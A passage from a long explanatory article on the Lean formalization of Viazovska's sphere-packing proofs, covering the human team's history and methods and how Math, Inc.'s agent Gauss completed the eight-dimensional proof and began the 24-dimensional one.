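The quantity in brackets therefore decreases as t grows, so if it is positive for all large t, it is positive for smaller t as well. For large t, the leading terms dominate. They are a multiple of q² for F and a multiple of q^(3/2) for G, so F′/F is close to 2 and G′/G is close to 3/2. This makes L positive for large t, and hence for all t.

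The identities in this proof are equations between polynomials in a few basic functions. A computer algebra system can check them in seconds, and Lee also gives derivations by hand. The blueprint for the Lean project uses Lee's argument instead of Viazovska's, so the formal proof of these inequalities doesn't need her interval arithmetic.

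## What had the human project built before Gauss finished the proof?

By January 2026 the human project had produced about 20,000 lines of Lean. The team had defined packings, density and the magic function, stated the eight-dimensional theorem, and proved much of the modular form theory the argument needs. They had not formally proved that a and b, the two functions Viazovska combines into the magic function, are eigenfunctions of the Fourier transform.

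### From a lecture in Lausanne to a public repository

On 29 November 2023 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, gave a lecture at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne where Viazovska works. Viazovska and Hariharan, a third-year Imperial undergraduate on an exchange year, were both in the audience, and Buzzard introduced them at the reception. The maintainers recount in the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project* that the idea was for Hariharan to learn Viazovska's proof from her by formalizing it.

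They began meeting in late February 2024, and the project's papers date the launch to March. Over the next three months they set up a repository and wrote some basic Lean code. Viazovska wrote the first blueprint herself, at Buzzard's suggestion, according to its current version, *Sphere Packing in Lean*, by Birkbeck, Hariharan and colleagues. She announced the project on 31 May 2024 at a workshop in Edinburgh, but the code stayed private until there was enough for others to build on.

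Three people joined soon afterwards. Chris Birkbeck, a number theorist at the University of East Anglia, had already been adding modular forms to Mathlib, often with David Loeffler. Seewoo Lee, a doctoral student at Berkeley, brought the algebraic proof of the two inequalities. Gareth Ma, an undergraduate at Warwick, was looking for a formalization project in number theory and analysis, and later wrote most of the basic code about packings. Over the summer, they and Hariharan set up a framework for the Cohn-Elkies bound.

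In late August, Hariharan met Bhavik Mehta by chance at EPFL. Mehta later supervised Hariharan's master's project at Imperial, on formalizing the construction of the magic function. The team kept the repository private for another academic year so as not to affect that project. *Viazovska's Magic Function in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, 2025), the resulting thesis, describes the formalization as "still being fairly far from complete".

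He submitted it on 9 June 2025. Four days later, Viazovska made the repository public during her talk *Formalizing the sphere packing problem in dimension 8* (2025) at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge.

The project was 23 months old when the team learned of Gauss's proof on 30 January 2026, and its code had been public for 33 weeks. Some accounts wrongly say the team had been working in public for more than two years by then. Outsiders had known about the project since Edinburgh and could read the blueprint shortly before the code, but they could not contribute while the repository was private.

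Once the project opened, people the team had not recruited contributed to it. Hariharan moved to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh for his doctorate and brought in David Renshaw and Aaron Lin. From 20 October 2025, the team held a weekly "packathon" in Pittsburgh and on Zoom to work together on the harder gaps. One gap was Poisson summation in higher dimensions, which the Cohn-Elkies bound depends on.

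### Early help from AI

AI systems were contributing to the project well before January. In late October 2025 the start-up Harmonic offered the team its theorem prover, Aristotle. Several pull requests followed, most of them from Pietro Monticone, who also helped run the project's website and automated checks. Math, Inc. sent some results from an earlier version of Gauss at about the same time and then stopped.

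The team also tried to set up a fair test of such systems. For the ItaLean workshop in Bologna that December, the organizers and the maintainers chose three tasks: one on modular forms, one on constructing the magic function and one on the inequalities. Each AI agent would get the informal proofs, the repository and Mathlib, and a fixed time limit. The maintainers wanted to run the agents themselves, so companies had to give them direct access. Only one company was willing and able to, and the team postponed the test.

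After ItaLean, Cameron Freer, a research scientist at MIT, submitted 36 pull requests within a few weeks. Freer had written a set of Lean skills for Anthropic's model Claude. The maintainers had merged 16 of the pull requests by the time they wrote their history. The repository's README, *Sphere Packing in Lean*, requires every pull request to pass automatic checks and get a reviewer's approval, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

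By January 2026 the maintainers were using AI models too. Birkbeck used Claude and Freer's skills to prove a version of the residue theorem, a standard tool for contour integrals. Hariharan used Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini and GPT-5.2 to prove that periodic packings come arbitrarily close to the highest density of any packing. The Cohn-Elkies argument needs this step, but the blueprint had only a reminder to fill in the proof. The "human" project that Gauss completed therefore already included work done with AI models, though people had planned the project and reviewed what went in.

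### What the team wanted

Hariharan and colleagues describe the goal as a proof that others can read, maintain and reuse, along with infrastructure for later work in related areas. They also wanted to understand the mathematics better, which was Hariharan's original aim. The project also trained people. Hariharan and Lee were students while they helped lead it, and Tito Sacchi, who led the work on one of the project's harder formulas, planned to write a bachelor's thesis under Viazovska.

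These aims favour slow work. A lemma about one function in eight dimensions may be enough to prove the theorem, but the next project will need it for many functions in any dimension. The team's editorial standards were fairly strict for the same reason, though a little below Mathlib's.

They also cared about finishing, and emphasized it more in their earlier statements than in their later ones. Hariharan's thesis presents the project as a challenge to the formalization community and an attempt to push proof assistants by formalizing a Fields Medal result only a few years after its publication. Hariharan compares the project with Flyspeck, Hales's verification of his proof of the Kepler conjecture, and hopes it will take much less time. In the announcement for an October 2025 talk in Cambridge, Hariharan (2025) wrote that nobody had yet formalized work both as recent and as highly acclaimed,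 and that success would be a milestone. A complete proof from any source would meet that goal, but it would do much less for the library or for the people who had hoped to learn by writing it.

### Defining a packing

The Lean definition of a packing, with comments added, is

```lean
structure SpherePacking (d : ℕ) where               -- d is the dimension
  centers : Set (EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin d))          -- a set of points
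  separation : ℝ                                    -- a real number
  separation_pos : 0 < separation := by positivity  -- proof that it is positive
  centers_dist : Pairwise                           -- proof that centres are far enough apart
    (separation ≤ dist · · : centers → centers → Prop)
```

A structure in Lean bundles several pieces of information into one object. Here two of the pieces are data and two are proofs, so anyone who creates a SpherePacking whose balls overlap must leave a gap in the proofs, which Lean reports. The command "by positivity" automatically proves that a separation such as √2 is positive, so users don't have to write that proof.

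The structure stores the centres and the separation, and a separate definition uses them to construct open balls with a radius of half the separation. If the team had stored the balls too, each new packing would have needed an additional proof that they matched the centres. The separation must be stored because the same centres can have balls of different sizes. It may be smaller than the actual minimum distance between centres, but the packing is then less dense than it could be.

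Density takes values in the non-negative real numbers with infinity added. Every set of such numbers has a least upper bound, so the team could define the sphere packing constant as the least upper bound of all densities before proving that it is finite.

These definitions need tests, since the kernel will accept a correct proof about a wrongly defined object. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, recount an early attempt to formalize a theorem about prime numbers with a definition under which no number was prime. Hariharan told them that stress-testing definitions is not foolproof, but that careful design and clever tests usually catch the bugs. One natural test for density is that it should not change if all the centres and the separation are multiplied by c. In d dimensions, the volume covered inside a ball of radius cR is then c^d times what it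 was inside a ball of radius R, and the ball's volume grows by the same factor. *Sphere Packing in Lean* gives the proof that the density stays the same. The lemma also lets later proofs assume whatever separation is convenient.

PeriodicSpherePacking extends this structure with a lattice, so every theorem about packings applies to periodic ones without being restated. It requires proofs that the lattice is discrete, that it spans the whole space, and that adding a lattice point to a centre always gives another centre. The E8 packing takes only a few lines to define, with a separation of √2 and the E8 lattice as both the lattice and the set of centres. The one substantial proof is that no two of its points are closer than √2.

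### Integrals along rectangles

In Lean, the team had to choose a specific path for each of the integrals that define a and b, although any sensible path works on paper. The choice affected everything that followed. Changing a path without changing the integral's value relies on the Cauchy-Goursat theorem, under which a function's integral around the edge of a region is zero if the function has a complex derivative throughout the region.

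The theorem is hard to formalize in general because it refers to the inside of a closed curve. By the Jordan curve theorem, every simple closed curve has an inside and an outside, which looks obvious but is notoriously difficult to prove. Hales formalized the Jordan curve theorem in another proof assistant in 2007, but nobody had done so in Lean. When Hariharan met Hales in March 2025, Hales first asked how the team would manage without it.

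Mathlib did have the Cauchy-Goursat theorem for rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides. Hariharan had first tried slanted paths, and had even bounded one of the integrals along them, before changing to these routes:

−1 → −1 + i → i,  1 → 1 + i → i,  0 → i,  i → i∞

Each arrow is one integral, so a and b each became a sum of six integrals where Viazovska has four.

The advantage appears in the proof of the double zeros, which requires bending infinite vertical contours towards i. The argument applies the theorem for rectangles to a rectangle between two vertical lines, with its top at height m. As m grows, the integral along the top tends to zero because the integrand decays, and the remaining integrals give the required equation for infinite lines. Hariharan had a sorry-free version of this by the time of the thesis. Contributors to a separate project on the prime number theorem independently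 proved equivalent results.

However, rectangles made the eigenfunction proof harder, because it substitutes w = −1/z, which turns straight lines into arcs of circles. The vertical path from −1 to −1 + i becomes a quarter-circle from 1 to (1 + i)/2, and the horizontal path from −1 + i to i becomes another from (1 + i)/2 to i. To match the definition of a, the proof must show that the integral along these arcs equals the integral along the straight route 1 → 1 + i → i.

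The two routes also meet the real line at 1, where the modular forms are not defined. The integrand tends to zero there because both routes leave the real line vertically, but a theorem that requires a well-behaved function on the whole boundary does not apply directly. Hariharan considered approximating each arc by a staircase of ever smaller squares, but found that even defining the staircases in Lean would be difficult. Circular paths would have made this step easier, but the infinite lines would then have been the problem. Hariharan and colleagues confirm that the team had not formalized the required theorem before Gauss did.

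### Bounding the integrals

The Cohn-Elkies bound also requires the magic function to be a Schwartz function, so the team had to show that all twelve integrals, and their derivatives, shrink fast enough. This is more delicate in Lean than on paper because Mathlib defines the integral of a function to be 0 when it has no finite integral. Even if f is at most g everywhere, the integral of f can then exceed the integral of g, so a proof that uses the comparison must first show that g has a finite integral. Some of those proofs were still sorries in the thesis. Hariharan wrote one file for each of the six integrals in a, all with nearly the same steps, so that the work could be reused for b by changing the formulas.

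The project also had to connect Viazovska's bounds, which treat a and b as functions of the distance r alone, to Lean's definition of a Schwartz function on eight-dimensional space, which involves derivatives in every direction. Mathlib had a theorem for passing from a one-variable function h to h(‖x‖²), but it required h to be a Schwartz function on the entire real line. The function e^(−πs) fails that requirement because it grows without limit as s becomes more negative, even though substituting s = ‖x‖² gives the bell curve, which is a Schwartz function. Since ‖x‖² is never negative, the behaviour of h for negative s should not matter. Hariharan planned a theorem that requires good behaviour only when s ≥ 0, and a related way of moving between dimensions was later a topic at the packathons.

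### Modular forms without contour integrals

Many identities in the proof are equations between modular forms. Mathematicians usually prove them by counting dimensions. The modular forms of a given weight make up a finite-dimensional space, so two of them are equal if enough of their coefficients agree. For the full group of symmetries, generated by z ↦ z + 1 and z ↦ −1/z, a formula gives the dimension for each weight.

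The textbook proof counts the zeros of f by integrating f′/f around a region with a curved lower edge. Formalizing this in Lean combines most of the difficulties of the previous sections, and zeros on the edge make it harder. *Formalizing modular forms* (Loeffler, 2026) describes the strategy that the blueprint adopted, which uses no contour integrals. Loeffler developed it in conversations with Birkbeck.

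The proof begins by showing that zero is the only modular form of negative weight. Birkbeck and Loeffler formalized this in autumn 2024, using a suggestion by Alex Kontorovich. They treat the form as a function of q and apply the maximum modulus principle, which states that a non-constant function with a complex derivative cannot reach its maximum absolute value inside a region.

The next step uses the discriminant Δ, which has no zeros in the upper half-plane and whose expansion begins with q. Dividing a cusp form of weight k (a modular form whose constant coefficient is zero) by Δ gives a modular form of weight k − 12. Multiplying by Δ reverses this, so the space of cusp forms of weight k has the same dimension as the space of modular forms of weight k − 12. For even k ≥ 4, the space of all modular forms of weight k has one more dimension than the space of cusp forms, which comes from an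 Eisenstein series with constant coefficient 1. The formula then follows by lowering the weight in steps of 12 until it is negative.

At weight 12, for example, the cusp forms correspond to the forms of weight 0, which are the constants, so they make up a one-dimensional space. Both Δ and (E4³ − E6²)/1728 lie in it, and both have q-expansions that begin with q, so they are equal. The hardest part was to show that Δ, defined as an infinite product, transforms correctly when −1/z replaces z. The proof uses E2, since Δ′ = E2·Δ.

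This part of the work is an example of what the team meant by reusable code. Its definition of E2 is now in Mathlib, and the Lean community's *Dimension formula and Sturm bound for level 1 modular forms* documents a Mathlib proof of the dimension formula that uses the same division by Δ. Neither the definition nor the formula refers to sphere packing, so both can be used in other work.

### Choosing a proof of the inequalities

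The last step was to prove the inequalities A(t) < 0 and B(t) > 0, for which Viazovska, Romik and Lee had each given a proof. After some discussion in 2024, the team chose Lee's algebraic proof, which was more convenient to formalize and gave them a reason to develop the theory of quasimodular forms in Lean.

The algebra rests on three identities of Ramanujan's, where ′ again stands for q d/dq:

E2′ = (E2² − E4)/12
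E4′ = (E2·E4 − E6)/3
E6′ = (E2·E6 − E4²)/2

These identities turn any derivative of a polynomial in E2, E4 and E6 into another such polynomial, and Lean can check equations between polynomials automatically. For example, the second identity gives the series for E2·E4 − E6 used to prove that F is positive on the imaginary axis. The team proved all three identities, along with similar ones for the theta functions. It also defined an operation that restricts a function to the imaginary axis, and proved basic lemmas about when the result is real or positive and how it behaves under differentiation.

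*Sphere Packing in Lean*, the blueprint, prints the second inequality with the same reversed sign as Lee's paper, but the proof below it is for the correct inequality.

### Two new tactics

The calculations led the team to write tactics of its own. Mathlib already had norm_num, which simplifies arithmetic with ordinary numbers but could not handle the imaginary unit i. The new tactic, norm_numI, splits a complex expression into its real and imaginary parts, has norm_num simplify each part, and puts them together again as a + bi. To simplify (1 + i)(1 + i·i·i), it works from the smallest pieces upwards:

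- i·i has real part 0·0 − 1·1 = −1 and imaginary part 0
- i·i·i has real part 0 and imaginary part −1
- 1 + i·i·i is 1 − i
- (1 + i)(1 − i) has real part 1 + 1 = 2 and imaginary part −1 + 1 = 0

At each stage the tactic also builds a proof that the new expression equals the old one, so the kernel can check the result. Heather Macbeth, who was teaching a seminar at Imperial on writing Lean tactics, supplied the skeleton, and Hariharan and Yunzhou Xie completed it.

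The other tactic, tendsto_cont, proves limits. If E2, E4 and E6 all tend to 1 as t grows, a reader can see that E2·E4 − E6 tends to 0, but a formal proof has to justify this from the continuity of multiplication and subtraction. The tactic does this for any continuous combination of functions whose limits are already known. The team used it for polynomials in the Eisenstein series and theta functions.

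### What was still missing

DeDeo and Duede counted about 1,362 declarations (named definitions, lemmas and theorems) in the project's code just before the news of Gauss's proof. Viazovska's paper has 12 theorems and propositions, 65 numbered formulas and perhaps twenty definitions in prose, so the unfinished formal version had about fourteen times as many statements.

The parts of the proof were in very different states:

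| Part of the proof | State before Gauss completed it |
|---|---|
| Packings, density, E8 and the main theorem | Definitions and statement complete |
| Cohn-Elkies bound | Framework in place; Poisson summation in higher dimensions a topic at the packathons |
| Dimension formula, E2, Δ and Ramanujan's identities | Proved |
| The functions a and b | Defined by six integrals each |
| Double zeros | Infinite contours done; formula for a in a pull request led by Sacchi |
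| Eigenfunction properties, â = a and b̂ = −b | No formal proof |
| The two inequalities | Supporting theory proved; final proofs left to a pull request |

The missing proof of the eigenfunction identity b̂ = −b was a serious gap, because without that identity, the inequality B(t) > 0 does not determine the sign of ĝ.

According to Math, Inc., the team estimated that dimension 8 would have taken six more months with existing tools. The company published this estimate, without a breakdown, when it announced the finished proof. The estimate seems plausible because the team members were mostly students and academics with other work to do, and their hardest remaining theorem about contours had been an open problem for them since at least June 2025.

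## What is Gauss, and how did it finish the eight-dimensional proof in five days?

Gauss is an agent built on a language model. It writes Lean code, runs Lean to see what fails, and revises the code until the proof compiles. For dimension 8, it started from the human team's blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean. It completed the proof of the main theorem in five days in the second half of January 2026.

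### The company and its agent

Math, Inc. is a small start-up in San Francisco. Jesse Han is its chief executive, and Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, also works there. Auguste Poiroux, a doctoral student at EPFL, helped launch the company in late summer 2025, according to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*. DARPA, the US military's research agency, supports Gauss through its expMath program. In their MIT talk *Gauss*, Lichtman and Han (2025) presented the agent as help for mathematicians who don't write formal code themselves.

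Gauss alternates between reasoning in ordinary mathematical language and writing Lean, and it can also take notes and search the literature. Its most useful tool is probably the Lean compiler, which either accepts an attempted proof or returns an error showing which step failed and what remained to be proved there. When a language model writes a proof in ordinary language, mistakes can go unnoticed for pages. Lean catches them at once, so Gauss can keep trying for hours without a person checking its work.

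The compiler cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. The logician Jason Rute gave a toy example when Math, Inc. introduced Gauss. Someone who needs to show that ½ is less than 1 might write `1/2 < 1` in Lean. By default, Lean treats these as natural numbers and rounds the division down, so the line means that 0 is less than 1. Lean accepts the proof, but the lemma is useless for real numbers. Poiroux replied that errors like this happened a few times in Gauss's first large project, and that later steps sometimes skipped the faulty lemmas and sometimes used them.

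### A first test on the prime number theorem

That first project was the strong prime number theorem. The ordinary theorem says that the number of primes up to x grows like x/log x. The strong form uses a more accurate estimate, the integral of 1/log t up to x, and shows that its error is at most a constant times x·e^(−c√(log x)) for some positive c. In January 2024, Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao set the challenge of formalizing the strong form. Math, Inc. announced in *Introducing Gauss, an agent for autoformalization* (2025) that Gauss had completed it after three weeks of effort, with about 25,000 lines of Lean.

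People helped a good deal. Poiroux (2025), in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, said that humans wrote the blueprint, although a language model supplied some of its informal proofs. When Gauss failed to prove a statement, it returned an analysis of what had gone wrong. The cause might be an incorrect Lean statement, too large a step, or a false informal statement. A mathematician then corrected the blueprint or added intermediate steps. One lemma, whose name suggests it shows that a certain integral is an antiderivative, ended up with its own branch of the dependency graph. The company's staff also checked the most important Lean statements by hand.

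Four of the Lean files came entirely from Gauss. Three more adapted code from Kontorovich and Tao's project. People changed a few statements in that code, and Gauss then repaired the proofs. Poiroux said that Math, Inc. had not trained Gauss on that project.

### Thirty gaps, then a stronger version

Math, Inc. approached the sphere-packing team in the autumn of 2025, when the repository had many sorries for volunteers to fill. At their first meeting, the team learned that Gauss had already filled 30 of them. The results covered modular forms, radial Schwartz functions and basic facts about packings. According to the maintainers' history on the Lean community site, the results also included a version of a contour integral that the team had been struggling with for months. Math, Inc. submitted only some of these proofs to the repository before the company went quiet.

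Poiroux told Scientific American that the company was too small to improve Gauss and work on the sphere-packing project at the same time, so it chose to improve Gauss. By mid-January 2026 it had a much stronger version, which repeated the prime number run in two to three days instead of three weeks. That speedup may overstate the improvement, because the blueprint had already been fully corrected and the finished Lean code had been public since September. The sphere-packing project was a better test because nobody had completed a formal proof that Gauss could have copied, and experienced people had found some of the remaining gaps hard.

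### The five-day run

The announcement on 23 February 2026 prompted technical questions, and Hariharan (2026) opened a thread for them in *Discussion for Autoformalization*. There, Poiroux identified the exact snapshot of the public repository from which Gauss had started. Gauss therefore had the blueprint and the definitions and theory that the team had already put into Lean.

The human contribution therefore came mostly before the run. Eric Wieser, a Lean developer, asked what people had done after that, and Poiroux's answers give this division of labour:

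| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Writing the blueprint and the key definitions | The human project, before the run |
| Proving the remaining results | Gauss |
| Upgrading the code to Lean 4.28.0 | Gauss, at a person's request |
| Converting the files to Lean's module system, which controls what each file shares with others | Gauss, at a person's request |
| Correcting norm_numI, the team's tactic for complex arithmetic | Gauss, at a person's request |
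| Resolving conflicts with newer changes in the repository | Poiroux, by hand |
| Giving mathematical hints or changing the blueprint | Nobody |

For the three requested tasks, people told Gauss what to do but not how to do it. Poiroux did not say whether the requests came during the five days or in the weeks before the announcement. The merge conflicts arose because the team kept working on the repository while Gauss worked from its snapshot. Poiroux took the blame for resolving some of them badly.

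The last row shows the main difference from the original prime number run, when mathematicians kept rewriting the blueprint around the agent's failures. This time, the blueprint was probably already good enough, and Gauss could probably bridge the larger steps without help. Viazovska and her colleagues had written and revised their blueprint over almost two years, but it had only a reminder in place of some proofs, and its treatment of the contour integrals stayed close to the published paper.

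The code grew from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, or 12,000 new lines a day. A later pass compressed it to 60,000, and Hariharan and colleagues report that this cleanup was harder for Gauss than producing the proof. (Math, Inc. gives about 70,000 lines as the size before it added dimension 24.) Gauss submitted the result to the repository as pull request 341.

Kevin Buzzard asked whether Gauss had needed any new definitions. Chris Birkbeck had another AI system, Codex, list them and got 161. From a brief look, most were small conveniences, such as a name for the half-plane of complex numbers with positive real part. Birkbeck concluded that people had written all the key definitions. So Gauss had to find proofs, but didn't have to decide how Lean should represent a packing or a modular form.

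Hariharan and colleagues are still working out how closely the proofs follow the blueprint. Their paper is the fullest published account of the run, but it is not independent of Math Inc. because Poiroux co-wrote it.

### The contour that touches the real line

Twelve minutes after Hariharan opened the thread, Thomas Browning asked, "What ended up happening with the annoyingly shaped contour?" He was asking about the missing step in the proof that a and b are eigenfunctions of the Fourier transform.

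The Fourier transform and the substitution w = −1/z turn the part of a that runs from −1 to i into an integral of

f(w) = φ₀(−1/(w − 1)) (w − 1)² e^(πi‖y‖²w)

This is the same integrand as in the part of a integrated from 1 to i. Only the paths differ, so the proof must show that integrating along the circular arcs gives the same result as integrating along the straight lines in the Lean definition. The region between the arcs and the lines is a wedge that narrows to a point at 1, on the real line.

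Mathlib's Cauchy-Goursat theorem for rectangles requires the function to be continuous on the whole rectangle, including its edges, and to have a complex derivative at all but countably many interior points. The point 1 is a bigger problem than the arcs, though less obvious, because any rectangle that covers the region has its lower edge on the real line, where φ₀ is undefined.

It doesn't help to declare that f(1) = 0. That makes f continuous along both routes but not on the rectangle, because f takes enormous values at other points close to 1. Consider the points

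z = 1 − 1/(N + i/t)

for a large whole number N and t = log N. Here −1/(z − 1) = N + i/t, so φ₀ has the value φ₀(i/t), which is about (36/π²)e^(2πt)/t². With t = log N, the exponential is N^(2π), or roughly N^6.28. The factor (z − 1)² is only about 1/N², which is far too small to compensate. As N grows, z approaches 1 and f(z) grows without limit.

These points approach 1 almost along the real line. Directly above 1 the behaviour is completely different. At z = 1 + iε, the value of φ₀ is φ₀(i/ε), or about 518,400·e^(−2π/ε), and at a height of only 0.1 the size of f is already below 10^(−23). More generally,

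Im(−1/(z − 1)) = Im z / |z − 1|²

Near 1, both routes lie inside a wedge above 1 whose sides slope at 45 degrees. In this wedge, |z − 1|² is at most 2(Im z)², so the right side is at least 1/(2 Im z). As z approaches 1, the right side therefore tends to infinity and φ₀ tends to zero.

Human contributors had worked much of this out in public. Massot (2025), in *Complex analysis*, asked the team that June which theorem it needed, and the discussion lasted weeks. At one point Buzzard doubted that the integral defining *a* converged. The published paper gives a bound on φ₀(z) of a constant times e^(−2πiz) for large Im z, which allows φ₀ to grow exponentially. The exponent should be 2πiz, which makes φ₀ shrink exponentially. After Bhavik Mehta and Seewoo Lee clarified the sign, Buzzard agreed that the usual theorem should be enough.

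Gauss proved the equality with what Hariharan and colleagues call a "wedge-set deformation" based on the Poincaré lemma. This lemma concerns expressions P dx + Q dy on a region without holes. If ∂P/∂y = ∂Q/∂x throughout the region, some function F has P and Q as its partial derivatives. For a complex integral, f(z) dz equals f dx + i f dy, and the condition becomes

∂f/∂y = i ∂f/∂x

which holds whenever f has a complex derivative. So f has an antiderivative F, with F′ = f. On a convex region there is even a formula for it. Fix a point z₀ and set

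F(z) = ∫(0 → 1) f(z₀ + t(z − z₀)) (z − z₀) dt

The integral of f along any path in the region is then F at the end minus F at the start. The shape of the path does not matter, so nobody has to prove what lies inside a curve or fill a curved region with rectangles.

Such an argument uses a limit to handle the point 1. It cuts off both routes at a small height ε above the real line. The remaining parts lie in the upper half-plane, which is convex, so their integrals differ only by the integral along the short horizontal segment that joins the cuts. That segment has length about ε² and lies inside the wedge, where f is tiny. As ε shrinks, the difference goes to zero, so the two full integrals are equal. The same reasoning works for b, since the function that replaces φ₀ also shrinks exponentially as height in the half-plane increases.

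Junyan Xu had suggested something close to this in June 2025, using an antiderivative on a suitable region and slightly shrunken copies of the contour. Mario Carneiro later proposed cutting the contour off near 1, and Heather Macbeth had worked on another approach to the same step. It is unclear whether Gauss found the idea independently, took it from the public discussion or reused its own proof from the autumn. The people in that discussion were capable of the mathematics, but nobody had turned it into finished Lean code. Gauss did so in separate files for a and b, but only for contours of this specific shape. The team would like to generalize the proof to a wider class of contours.

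### A theorem the proof did not need

Gauss also proved that, for any subgroup of finite index in the full group of symmetries, the modular forms of a given weight make up a finite-dimensional space. A subgroup has finite index if finitely many shifted copies of it cover the full group. The blueprint included the finite-dimensionality result only as a pleasant corollary, and the human team had already proved it for the full group.

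The group Γ(2), whose modular forms Viazovska uses in b, is an example of how the general case can follow. It has index 6 in the full group, so a modular form f of weight 2 for Γ(2) has six versions under the full group. Their product is a modular form of weight 12 for the full group. If the first two coefficients of f are zero in its expansion in powers of e^(πiz), then two of the six versions, f(z) and f(z + 1), are divisible by q, so the product is divisible by q². Dividing the product by Δ² leaves a modular form of weight −12, which must be zero, so the product is zero and so is f. The first two coefficients therefore determine f, and the space has dimension at most 2.

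This also gives a quick proof of Jacobi's identity θ00⁴ = θ01⁴ + θ10⁴. All three functions have weight 2, and the first two coefficients on each side agree because (1 − 8 e^(πiz)) + 16 e^(πiz) = 1 + 8 e^(πiz).

The compression pass had removed the general theorem as unnecessary for the main result. Birkbeck, who wanted the theorem for Mathlib, pointed this out on the day of the announcement, and Poiroux restored it within the hour.

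During the run, Gauss also found and corrected a typo in Viazovska's published paper. It was a misprint, not a logical flaw in the proof as some reports claimed. A misprint can mislead a careful reader even when the theorem and the intended argument are correct, as happened when a sign error confused Buzzard.

### What Math, Inc. has not disclosed

Anand Rao Tadipatri asked in Hariharan's thread how long the run had taken and how many parts of it had run in parallel. Poiroux replied that it took five days but didn't say how many parts ran in parallel. The speed is hard to interpret without that number, because a hundred agents working for five days would do 500 agent-days of work rather than the five done by a single agent, and the computing bill would be correspondingly larger.

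Math Inc. has not published Gauss's cost, its architecture or how much computation it used. Nor has the company said which language model Gauss used, or whether it trained its own. After the prime number run, users asked Poiroux about cost and training rewards but got no answer, and Rute suggested that Gauss might simply be an elaborate system around existing models. In the same discussion, Matthew Ballard asked a question that mentioned terabytes of memory, which suggests that many copies of Lean were running at once, at least in September 2025.

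Math, Inc. also hasn't released the intermediate history of the code. Wieser didn't expect it to, and asked only for a simplified record with all of Gauss's changes in one step and Poiroux's conflict resolutions in another. Poiroux had already said that he could share only the starting snapshot. Outsiders can compare that snapshot with the finished code, but they can't see how often Gauss failed, which gaps took longest or where it changed its approach.

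By the end of March 2026 the company had released an open-source tool called OpenGauss. SourcePulse's *OpenGauss* describes it as a front end that lets several agents work on a Lean project. Its commands for drafting, proving and formalizing pass the work to the Lean skills that Cameron Freer wrote for Claude. Math, Inc.'s installation instructions include adding Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, if the user doesn't have it, and then choosing a model. OpenGauss shows one way to organize such work with tools that were mostly public already, but it doesn't show what the company ran in January.

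In *Scaling up autoformalization*, a talk on 31 March, Lichtman (2026) said that Gauss had increased its code generation by three orders of magnitude within a year. The projects that Math, Inc. lists grew by a smaller factor of about 57, from 3,500 lines in June 2025 to about 200,000 for both sphere-packing proofs in February 2026. Lichtman may have been counting from an earlier starting point or including code that Gauss later discarded.

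## How was the 24-dimensional proof formalized without a blueprint?

For dimension 24, Gauss worked from the published 2016 proof instead of a blueprint and searched the literature for what the paper left out. It could also build on the finished eight-dimensional proof, which follows the same plan. The mathematicians who first solved dimension 24 had relied on that similarity too. Viazovska posted her eight-dimensional proof on 14 March 2016. Scientific American reports that Henry Cohn then persuaded her to work with several collaborators, including Abhinav Kumar, Stephen Miller and Danylo Radchenko, and they solved dimension 24 within a week.

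### A lattice without short points

E8 and the Leech lattice are both even, meaning that every squared length is an even number, and unimodular, meaning that they have one point per unit of volume. Cohn shows that every even unimodular lattice is its own dual, and notes that these lattices exist only in dimensions that are multiples of 8. Niemeier classified the 24 such lattices in dimension 24 in a 1968 doctoral thesis. Of these, only the Leech lattice has no points of squared length 2.

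That one property determines how many points the lattice has at every distance. Take the series in which the coefficient of qⁿ is the number of points with squared length 2n. As the lecture notes in Harvard's *The Niemeier lattices* (2019) explain, in dimension 24 this series is always E4³ + cΔ for some integer c, so it begins

1 + (720 + c) q + (179,280 − 24c) q² + …

For the Leech lattice the coefficient of q is 0, so c = −720. The next coefficient is 179,280 + 17,280 = 196,560, the number of balls that each ball touches. *A Breakthrough in Sphere Packing* (De Laat and Vallentin, 2016) states that no ball in 24 dimensions can touch more balls of its own size, and that only the Leech arrangement reaches this number.

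The packing is unusually dense for its dimension. Record densities generally fall as the dimension rises, but in Cohn's table the density for dimension 24 (0.0019295743) is higher than the density for dimension 23 (0.0019053281).

### The magic function in 24 dimensions

The balls in the Leech packing have radius 1, so the Cohn-Elkies bound needs a function f with s = 2. Poisson summation over the Leech lattice forces f and f̂ to be zero at every nonzero distance between lattice points (√4, √6, √8 and so on). As in dimension 8, all these zeros are double except the first zero of f, where f changes sign.

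The Leech lattice has no points at distance √2, so f and f̂ don't have to be zero there, and both equal 1/156. Viazovska's method supplies the zeros with the factor sin²(πr²/2). This factor also has a double zero at √2, which the new proof has to cancel completely.

The Fourier transform of a bell curve now contains z^(−12) instead of z^(−4), so the weights of the modular forms drop by 8. For the eigenvalue +1, Cohn and colleagues use

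φ = [25E4⁴ − 49E6²E4 + 48E6E4²E2 + (25E6² − 49E4³)E2²] / Δ²

and define, for r > 2,

a(r) = −4 sin²(πr²/2) ∫(0 → i∞) φ(−1/z) z¹⁰ e^(πir²z) dz

The numerator contains no power of E2 above the square, so the transformation rule for E2 gives

z¹⁰ φ(−1/z) = z² φ(z) + z φ₁(z) + φ₂(z)

where φ, φ₁ and φ₂ don't change when z moves by 1. This again behaves like a quadratic polynomial in z. The contours bend as they did in dimension 8, the combined weight above i is 2φ(z), and the substitution w = −1/z rearranges the integrals to give â = a.

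The extra power of Δ in the denominator makes the weight grow faster. For large t, the terms that matter in t¹⁰φ(i/t) are

−(864/π²) e^(4πt), (725,760/π) t e^(2πt) and (113,218,560/π) t

Integrating the first against e^(−πr²t) gives a multiple of 1/(r² − 4), which cancels one of the two zeros at r = 2. The second gives a multiple of 1/(r² − 2)² and cancels both zeros at √2. The last gives a multiple of 1/r⁴, which cancels the fourth-order zero at the origin.

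The growth conditions determine the coefficients 25, 48 and 49 up to scale. Quasimodular forms of the required kind are combinations of five products of E2, E4 and E6. For φ to shrink like q, the first three coefficients in the q-expansion of the numerator must be zero. A fourth condition removes a term that would grow like t e^(4πt). These four linear equations in five unknowns leave only the scale free. Cohn and colleagues originally found φ by matching numerical values that Cohn and Miller had conjectured.

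For the eigenvalue −1 they use

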